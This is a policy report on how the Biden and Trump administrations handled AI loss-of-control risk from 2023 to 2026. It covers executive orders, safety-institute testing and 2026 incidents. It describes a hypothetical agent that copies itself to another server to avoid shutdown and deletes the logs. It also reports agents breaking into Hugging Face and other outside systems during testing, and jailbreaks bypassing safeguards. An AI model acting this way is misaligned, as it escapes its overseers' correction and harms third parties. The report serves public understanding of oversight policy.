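# How US administrations have treated AI loss of control as a near-term concern, 2023–2026

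## What is AI loss of control, and what did the Biden administration do about it?

AI loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably notice, correct or stop it. Researchers and officials disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. On October 30, 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of powerful AI models. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, then brought back some federal controls in 2026, most of them voluntary.

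In a hypothetical case of AI loss of control, a company gives an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) the job of keeping a website running. The agent works out that a scheduled shutdown would interrupt the job. Without being asked to, it copies itself to a rented server elsewhere and deletes the log entries that would reveal the copying. The engineers then switch off the original, unaware that the copy exists.

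Loss of control differs from both misuse and ordinary malfunction. When a criminal gets a model to help break into a bank, the model is doing what its user wants, and the harm starts with the user. When an insurer's software wrongly drops a sick customer, the result can be a disaster for the customer, but the insurer's staff can find the error and turn the software off. These categories can overlap, since a criminal might release an agent on purpose and then lose track of it. The distinctions still matter for policy because the remedies differ. For example, training a model to refuse criminals' requests does nothing about a model that hides its own actions.

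Speeches alone are weak evidence of whether a government treats loss of control as a near-term concern, meaning a risk that is possible within a few years and calls for action now. To help judge this, the report uses four tests of its own, which no agency has adopted.

- Does the government name the risk, as something separate from misuse?
- Does it measure the risk, by testing models for the abilities or behavior involved?
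- Does it impose duties because of the risk?
- Does it put a date on the risk?

Much of the policy argument depends on timing. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed in the center's commentary on Biden's order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), that people who disagree about how strict AI regulation should be often have an underlying disagreement about how soon acute threats will arrive.

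### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covered many subjects, including workers, privacy and civil rights. The part relevant to loss of control starts by defining a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Such a model learns from broad data, mostly without human labels. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

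The three examples given of such a risk are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for software flaws; and making it possible to escape human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are misuse. The third is something else, although the wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the model or a person does the evading.

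Adding safeguards to a model did not exempt it from the definition. Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, explained in the CNAS commentary that companies train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can remove the refusals with further training, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

Biden then gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to develop one. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from intruders. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters that make up the model), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

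The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on a short list of subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Self-replication is the item closest to loss of control because, as the website example suggests, engineers cannot be sure of switching off a system that copies itself. But the interim rule covered only tests that companies had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report on it.

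Biden made the reports compulsory without a new law from Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. Scharre pointed out in the CNAS commentary that companies still did not need government approval before releasing a model, and that the order did not say what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate.

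The Commerce Department was to set the technical conditions that determined which models had to be reported, and to keep them up to date. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

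Engineers estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction about each token, and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it is about 1.02 × 10^26, just over. The estimate reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but nothing in particular happens to the model's behavior at that point.

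The administration set the threshold above every model then in use. Scharre reported in the CNAS commentary that officials wanted to cover future systems but not existing ones. According to leaked information cited there, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The computation used to train large models was doubling about every ten months. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes a little under two years, so the order looked only a short way ahead.

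Critics object that computation is a poor proxy for danger. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a 2024 report on models whose weights anyone can download, published by the Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet policy agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's *Recommendations* warned that better algorithms and chips may gradually make any numerical measure obsolete. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, is too small to meet the order's definition, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools are smaller still, with only hundreds of millions of parameters.

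The Llama case is stronger evidence against the parameter minimum than against the computation threshold. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion, so by the rule of thumb their training took similar amounts of computation, roughly 7 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 operations.

NTIA accepted operation counts as a rough first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and Biden had told Commerce to revise the threshold as the field changed. This seems good enough for a reporting requirement, since a false alarm means some paperwork for a company. It helps less with loss of control, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether it deceives its overseers, and no operation count can show that.

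### The AI Safety Institute and its tests

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do such testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside NIST and made it responsible for evaluating the most advanced models and developing standards for testing them (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023).

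The institute had to ask AI companies for access to their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that on August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that such memoranda are not legally binding.

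This led to two published tests in late 2024, both run jointly with the institute's British counterpart. One covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other OpenAI's o1. The testers had access to the models for a limited period before release and gave the companies their findings in advance, but the public reports appeared only after the models were released.

Most of the testing concerned abilities that a malicious person could use. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. On biology questions, o1 did about as well as the other models. The testers also tried to get around Claude's safeguards, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly known methods for doing so worked in most cases.

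The tests of AI development are more closely related to loss of control. Many people who worry about loss of control think automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, is the step that would make it a near-term risk. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave a more cautious reason for the tests in their report on o1. They wrote that measuring this ability helps in understanding AI progress and risk generally, and that a model unable to assist a cyberattack might still help someone build a model that could.

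The American testers used nine machine-learning problems, one of which was to train a program that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple baseline, and 100% meant matching the best human entry. In the November report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the new Claude an average of 57%, with a standard error of about seven points, and its predecessor 46%, a gap they did not consider statistically significant. In December, o1 scored 48%. The testers also retested the new Claude in that round, with twice as many attempts and different limits on each one, and its score fell to 49%, a large enough change to show that these measurements are rough.

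The British testers set some longer tasks, which the 2024 models mostly failed. On their machine-learning tasks, which take a human expert between one and six hours, Claude's success rate was 5% in US AISI and UK AISI's first report, and o1's was 2% in the second.

The British tests of o1 included a task called "Avoid Shutdown", which had 28 variants. The agent had to arrange for a program to write a particular value to a file after the agent had gone offline, even though an adversary might be killing the processes it had left behind. US AISI and UK AISI classified the task as software engineering. A runaway system would certainly need this skill, but the task measured whether a model could do it on request. The published tests did not examine whether a model would try it unasked. Both reports also included a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as showing whether a model was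 safe to release.

Biden had given the institute more specific instructions between the agreements and the published tests. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated October 24, made the institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary safety testing and told it to assess "system autonomy" along with cyber, biological and chemical risks. If companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release and within 180 days. It was to check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities.

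This is the closest any of Biden's instructions to the institute comes to an order to look for loss of control. But the word "malicious" makes it ambiguous, because a malicious user may have started an agent that then attacks a target autonomously. The same memorandum called for written guidance to developers, and the topics it listed were weapons, hacking, harassment and the prevention of improper use, but not autonomy. The institute's first draft guidelines, which the White House had announced in July 2024, were also about misuse.

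The 180 days ended on April 22, 2025, three months after Biden left office. That June, the Trump administration renamed the institute and revised its mission.

### How seriously officials took the risk

Harris announced the institute in a speech at the US embassy in London, on the eve of joining an international summit on AI safety. In the speech, published by the White House as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris acknowledged "existential threats" from AI and called them profound. The examples were AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, so even the existential threats Harris described involved people misusing the technology. Harris then turned to harms already under way: an older patient removed from a health plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked photographs, and a young father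 imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Harris asked whether these harms were not existential for the people suffering them, and argued that AI safety had to cover the full spectrum of threats.

One can read this as a change of subject or as a fair point about priorities. The speech did not deny that control could be lost, but it did not mention that the president had included that possibility in an executive order two days earlier.

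In the CNAS commentary, Scharre called the order's three risks (bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) "somewhat speculative," but added that the leading models already showed early signs of the relevant abilities. Scharre did not describe loss of control as more speculative than the other two, though the remark is easy to quote as a dismissal.

The Commerce Department singled out loss of control in a footnote to NTIA's *Glossary*, part of the 2024 report on downloadable models. The footnote explains the order's third example as the "as-yet speculative risk" that AI systems will evade human control, for instance by deception or self-replication. NTIA reasoned that such harm would probably require abilities beyond those of known systems, along with more permissions and resources than people then gave them, and that agents at the time could not carry out complex, open-ended tasks on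 their own. NTIA noted that downloadable models complicated this, because anyone can remove the safeguards and run the models with wider permissions than the developer intended. It concluded that it could not yet discuss the risk in depth.

This was a reasonable description of mid-2024, and the British results from a few months later support it. But it depended on what agents could not yet do, so it would not stay accurate for long.

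The report's main finding was that NTIA had too little evidence either to justify restricting the release of model weights or to rule out restrictions later. It proposed that the government collect evidence on specific risks, set a threshold for each and act when a model crossed one. It especially wanted early warning signs, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

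### The four tests applied

The Biden administration named the risk of AI loss of control. Commerce read the order's third example as describing something other than misuse, and used the words "loss of control" in a footnote. Senior officials seldom described the risk so plainly in public, if Harris's speech is a guide.

The Biden administration made partial progress on measuring the risk. By the end of 2024, government testers had published figures on abilities that a system would need to escape control, but nothing on whether models were inclined to use those abilities against their operators. The October memorandum called for more measurement of the abilities.

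Biden's executive order legally required developers of the largest models to tell the government what they had found about self-replication. It did not require them to test for self-replication or to withhold a model because of it, and the government's own testers could get access to models only if the companies agreed.

The administration did not say when loss of control might happen. The many deadlines in the order and the memorandum are for agencies to finish paperwork. Biden did tell the Energy Department to build tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI abilities, but the threats listed in the Federal Register text are nuclear, biological, chemical and to infrastructure and energy. The memorandum refers to "near-future" systems without saying when they might arrive. The computation threshold implied that a new class of model was perhaps two years off, but no official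 document connected that estimate to when people might lose control of one.

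## What did the Trump administration reverse in 2025, and what did it keep?

In 2025, the Trump administration changed how officials talked about AI risk more than it changed policy. On January 20, the first day of his new term, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute and the policy of testing models by agreement with their developers, but in June it renamed the institute and gave it a new list of risks that left out autonomy.

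### Two orders in January

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or Executive Order 14148, revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other orders and actions. In the preamble, Trump attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that there had been signs of the repeal during the transition, over concerns that Biden's order stifled innovation.

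Trump ended a reporting requirement that Biden had imposed by executive order, which he could do with an order of his own. Companies training models above the 10^26-operation threshold no longer had to tell the federal government about the training run, how they protected the weights, or what their red-team tests had found about self-replication.

Trump also told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend, within 45 days, which ones to scrap. That put the October 2024 memorandum in doubt, including its instruction to test whether models could carry out malicious behavior autonomously. In a White House letter to Congress on March 17, Trump confirmed that Biden's AI order had ended but said that a 2015 national emergency over malicious hacking remained in effect. The emergency had been declared in an order that Biden's AI order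 amended.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The only defect in AI systems that the order mentions is ideological bias.

Trump did not cancel everything that agencies had done on AI under Biden. He told three senior advisers to review those agencies' actions and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or obstructed it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise, rather than withdraw, two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Neither of Trump's orders mentions the AI Safety Institute or its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those agreements depended on the companies' consent, which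 the revocation of Biden's AI order did not affect.

### Vance in Paris and Rome

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of the same series as the 2023 safety summit that Harris attended. He opened by saying he would discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He later added that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

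Vance also said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation are very often companies that already have an advantage in the market. When such a company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

Near the end, Vance conceded that none of this meant "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He did not say which concerns should remain or who should deal with them.

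Vance's speech did not mention loss of control. The dangers he described all came from people and institutions: authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for surveillance and propaganda, officials who censor, and companies that build political bias into their products. He closed with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. Because a sword does nothing until someone picks it up, the comparison covers misuse but not an AI system that acts against its owner.

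The United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign the summit's declaration. An unnamed White House official told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2025), that signing would be inappropriate before Trump's AI plan was ready. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, objected in the same report that the country risked missing the benefits of international cooperation. The US refusal is weak evidence of the administration's view on loss of control, since the declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI.

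The speech pleased advocates of light regulation. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary, European-style rules. Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" after summits in Britain and South Korea that had focused on safety.

Vance came closer to the subject in May, in an interview in Rome with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). When the conversation turned to whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance did not dismiss the idea, but he raised the problem that China might not pause as well.

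In that answer, Vance was more open than in the Paris speech, accepting that a government might have to respond to a loss of control. But his condition is very hard to meet, because a government can nearly always suspect a rival of carrying on in secret. Vance did not propose a way to check, and without one, the China problem rules out a pause however strong the evidence of danger becomes.

In the same interview, Vance said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring, and that the Church was (Catholic News Agency, 2025). Moral leadership is different from technical oversight, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a refusal to test models.

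### From safety institute to standards center

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

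The tasks listed below that complaint change much less, and most match the institute's work in 2024. CAISI stays inside NIST and remains the industry's main contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, writes voluntary guidelines and evaluates models for national security risks. Lutnick did not mention the existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in his statement.

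For loss of control, the important change was in which risks the government chose to assess. Biden's October 2024 memorandum included "system autonomy" among them. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His list leaves out autonomy and the earlier check on whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models, and his statement does not mention loss of control.

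The list begins with "such as", so CAISI can also test for other risks. The word "demonstrable" is more of a problem. Government testers can show that a model solves a hacking challenge because the challenge has an answer. It is harder to show whether a model would evade its operators, and the usual way to find out is to run the kind of test that the list omits. If staff need a demonstration before they can start testing, they may never run those tests.

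The tasks Lutnick gave CAISI include searching adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", under the heading of foreign influence. The concern is that a foreign government may have tampered with its product. The task doesn't cover an American model that hides its actions from its American developer, although some of the same testing methods might catch it.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, said the new name marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025)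 reported both more attention to AI's commercial potential and continued evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities.

MacKenzie's account fits most of the center's published tasks better than Carvao's does. Carvao has a point about loss of control, although the change mostly removed an instruction rather than an established program. The institute's published tests had mainly been about misuse.

### The AI Action Plan

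Trump's January order called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House released it on July 23, according to the law firm Skadden (2025), whose summary highlighted deregulation, permitting, government purchasing and export controls. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares AI to the space race and says that the United States and its allies must win. The science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, signed the introduction.

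The last of the introduction's three general principles does address danger: the government must prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology, and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The last phrase is broad enough to cover loss of control, though that risk was hardly unforeseen, since President Biden had described it in an executive order less than two years earlier.

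Three sections of the plan come closest to addressing loss of control. One calls for investment in "interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. Control is the study of how to keep a system within limits even when nobody can be sure it is trustworthy. Robustness is a system's ability to behave reliably under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Someone worried about loss of control would want all three kinds of research. The White House put them under "Accelerate AI Innovation", a few pages after the proposals for cutting red tape.

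The plan's section on incident response is under infrastructure, next to cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Incident response plans would be useful if an agent escaped, as they would after an ordinary failure or an attack. The third section, on evaluating frontier models, is under diplomacy and security and concerns "national security risks". Neither the introduction nor any of the headings names a model escaping human control as a risk in itself.

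The plan also gives CAISI a different kind of work, studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and helping to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk.

The plan's support for downloadable models bears more directly on control. In 2024, NTIA proposed that the government watch for warning signs that might justify restricting them. The 2025 plan leaves whether to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and asks the same agency to help smaller businesses adopt such models. The White House gives several good reasons to want open models, including research access and the handling of sensitive data.

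All of these are recommendations to federal agencies. The plan does not require AI companies to test for the risk that their models might escape.

### The case for the reversal

The administration's main argument was that if AI will decide economic and military power, slowing American companies helps any rival that does not slow down. Vance asked Douthat whether a pause by one country might only hand the lead to another. This is the strongest version of the argument because it applies even to a government that takes loss of control seriously.

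This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one for revoking Biden's order, which required reports rather than a pause. A large company can write a report about a training run in very little time. Winning the race also doesn't solve the problem if the winner cannot control what it has built. For someone who takes that possibility seriously, the race is a reason to spend more on control research, which the Action Plan did at least recommend.

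Vance's warning about incumbents also has some merit, since established firms can afford lawyers that start-ups cannot. But Biden's reporting duty fell mainly on companies rich enough to train the largest models, so ending it spared incumbents the most paperwork. Vance's argument is stronger against a licensing system, which might keep newcomers out. Even then, a company can have a selfish reason for describing a real risk.

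Sacks made the most developed case against the worry itself in a post on X on August 9, 2025, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced. He wrote that "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and reach godlike superintelligence. He argued that instead the best models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different specialties. He added that five major American companies were competing and that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.

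So power was spreading out. Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, which competition would make harder. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed, and added that OpenAI's new GPT-5 was a pleasing model but wasn't evidence for the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian.

The post does provide evidence against one scenario, in which a single system becomes so much more capable than the rest that nobody can resist it. If several companies have models of similar strength and one escapes, the others could help find and stop it.

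But loss of control doesn't require a runaway lead. The website agent in the earlier example needs only a rented server and inattentive engineers. If five companies have similar models, there are five systems to keep under control, and a company in a close race has a reason to shorten its tests. The evidence also covers a short period. Companies were overtaking one another in mid-2025, which shows that no takeoff had begun by then. It is much weaker evidence of what will happen once AI can do most AI research, when many of the people Sacks was answering expect trouble to start.

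Only one of Sacks's points is directly about control. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still had to supply the goals, write detailed prompts and verify the output. This was a fair description of much commercial use at the time. But an AI agent can do harm without setting its own goals, if it pursues a goal its owner gave it by means the owner would have forbidden.

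Sacks admitted that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) cautioned that today's leaders could still lose to a company that does not exist yet, just as Google came to dominate internet search after the industry had seemed settled.

By November the argument had become more personal. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed $1 billion effort funded by billionaires connected with effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with its money and has made AI risk one of its causes. Knowing who funds warnings about AI is useful, but it does not settle whether engineers can switch off a system that is copying itself.

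Trump also made the official verdict on Biden's policy harsher. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December executive order, he called the 2023 order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Critics reply that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Kahn (2026) made this argument in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, when Sacks likened an AI company chief's proposals to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Biden's order is a poor test of either view because it lasted less than fifteen months and required nothing of most companies.

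### The four tests in 2025

The largest change was that the government mostly stopped naming the risk. Biden's order had described models escaping human control. Trump's January orders, Vance's Paris speech and Lutnick's statement did not mention this, and the Action Plan recommended research on control without naming escape as the danger. Vance discussed the possibility in May only after an interviewer brought it up.

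Federal testing of AI changed less than one would expect from the speeches. The government kept its testing center, its reliance on voluntary agreements and its main focus on hacking and weapons. It no longer had the explicit instruction to assess autonomy, which the Biden administration had issued only three months before leaving office.

In 2025, the Trump administration ended the requirement that developers report any signs of self-replication they found in very large models. That requirement, in force in 2024, had been limited, because the Biden administration never required developers to look for such signs.

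Neither administration gave a date for loss of control. Sacks treated the prediction of a takeoff as having failed because none had happened by August 2025, but he gave no date of his own and named no result that would show the danger was getting close.

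## How did the administration respond when AI agents broke out of testing in 2026?

The Trump administration responded mainly by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, and other developers disclosed similar incidents. In September, Trump and six companies signed a short, legally non-binding accord that addresses models hacking in "unintended ways".

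The administration had started to move back toward testing in May, before the break-in, because officials worried that people would use new models to hack.

### Early access to models

On May 5, CAISI reached agreements for early access to new models. Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies involved. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that an interagency task force would evaluate models before their public release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a "sharp reversal" of the earlier hands-off policy. That description fits the White House better than CAISI, which had been responsible for making voluntary testing agreements since June 2025.

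Much of the pressure came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public over safety concerns, and the White House began preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. Restricting Mythos could help only temporarily, because experts soon realized that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar abilities or would have them before long, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026).

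### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. Sacks, who had already left his post as AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a scaled-back version in private on June 2. It was friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts had suggested, according to the law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

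The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates a category of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Trump gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build the benchmark and design a voluntary review with developers.

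Under that review, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let the partners fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

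Hacking ability is a better measure of danger than Biden's computation threshold, because testers can observe it directly. But Trump's category covers only hacking and leaves out the other two risks in Biden's definition, weapons and the evasion of human control. A model that was mediocre at hacking but skilled at deceiving its developer would not qualify.

Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research agency, warned in its briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to identify the risks.

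The order also addresses misuse by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Federal hacking law is a poor fit for an agent that breaks in without anyone asking it to, because the law mostly applies to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally.

The Congressional Research Service saw the June order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks and other outside threats. This is a fair reading of the June order, though Biden's order had also dealt with hacking and weapons.

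The administration was also willing to force a company to act when the concern was hacking. According to the same briefing, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The government is therefore not limited to voluntary agreements, even if it prefers them.

### The June memorandum on national security

Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, according to the Congressional Research Service, though Klare dates it June 6. The memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, but it also requires them to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

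This sounds like a rule against loss of control, and it may work as one. Agencies must also test and verify their systems, and an agency that did this properly would check whether an AI agent stops when told to.

But the administration was also arguing with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who should control how the company's AI was used. In February, as Klare recounts, Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk". The memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. In that context, calling a system controllable could simply mean that the vendor cannot restrict it.

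Klare thinks evidence of models getting around their guardrails also helped change the administration's mind. If so, the June 2 order reflects little of that concern.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was running a test with about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

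This was only a partial loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI did not stop them before they broke into another company. But people found out, unlike the engineers in the earlier website example.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without authorization during evaluations (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early August, Meta became the third major lab to disclose an incident, after its Muse Spark 1.1 model breached another company's systems (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) also lists Google among the developers involved and government agencies among the victims.

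These cases exposed a weakness in the June order. The agents got out while companies were still testing them, but the order's review takes place shortly before a developer shares a model with partners. That may be too late for a model that is dangerous during testing. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argued that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

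### From monitoring to an accord

The White House was monitoring the Hugging Face breach by July 23, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Trump also spoke about controls on AI.

On August 4, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the framework for reviewing models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that officials had no plan to publish it. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions on a hacking test could train its model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see why the procedure itself should be secret. Nolan reported that smaller labs were unhappy, and it is difficult to prepare for a review without knowing its rules. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the government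 checks for the behavior seen in July or only for hacking skill.

In a social media post on September 21, Trump dismissed fears that AI will kill us. The same day, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a call for governments to require testing of the most advanced models and to have independent experts review them. The United States did not sign, nor did Britain, China, Russia or France, according to AFP.

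Trump rejected predictions of human extinction but did not address the more modest concern that developers can lose control of AI agents. That can happen without any deaths, as it did when the Hugging Face agents did something their developer did not want.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, arguing for legal liability and proposing that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents. Making companies pay for what their agents do gives them a reason to contain those agents, and officials do not have to decide how. This works best when the victim is easy to identify and the company can afford the damages, as with Hugging Face. It works much worse for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, since nobody can collect the difference.

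The courts may soon test the idea. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. This was a small step toward easing Vance's 2025 worry about pausing while China carried on. Trump was unenthusiastic, saying on September 29: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

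### The White House Accord

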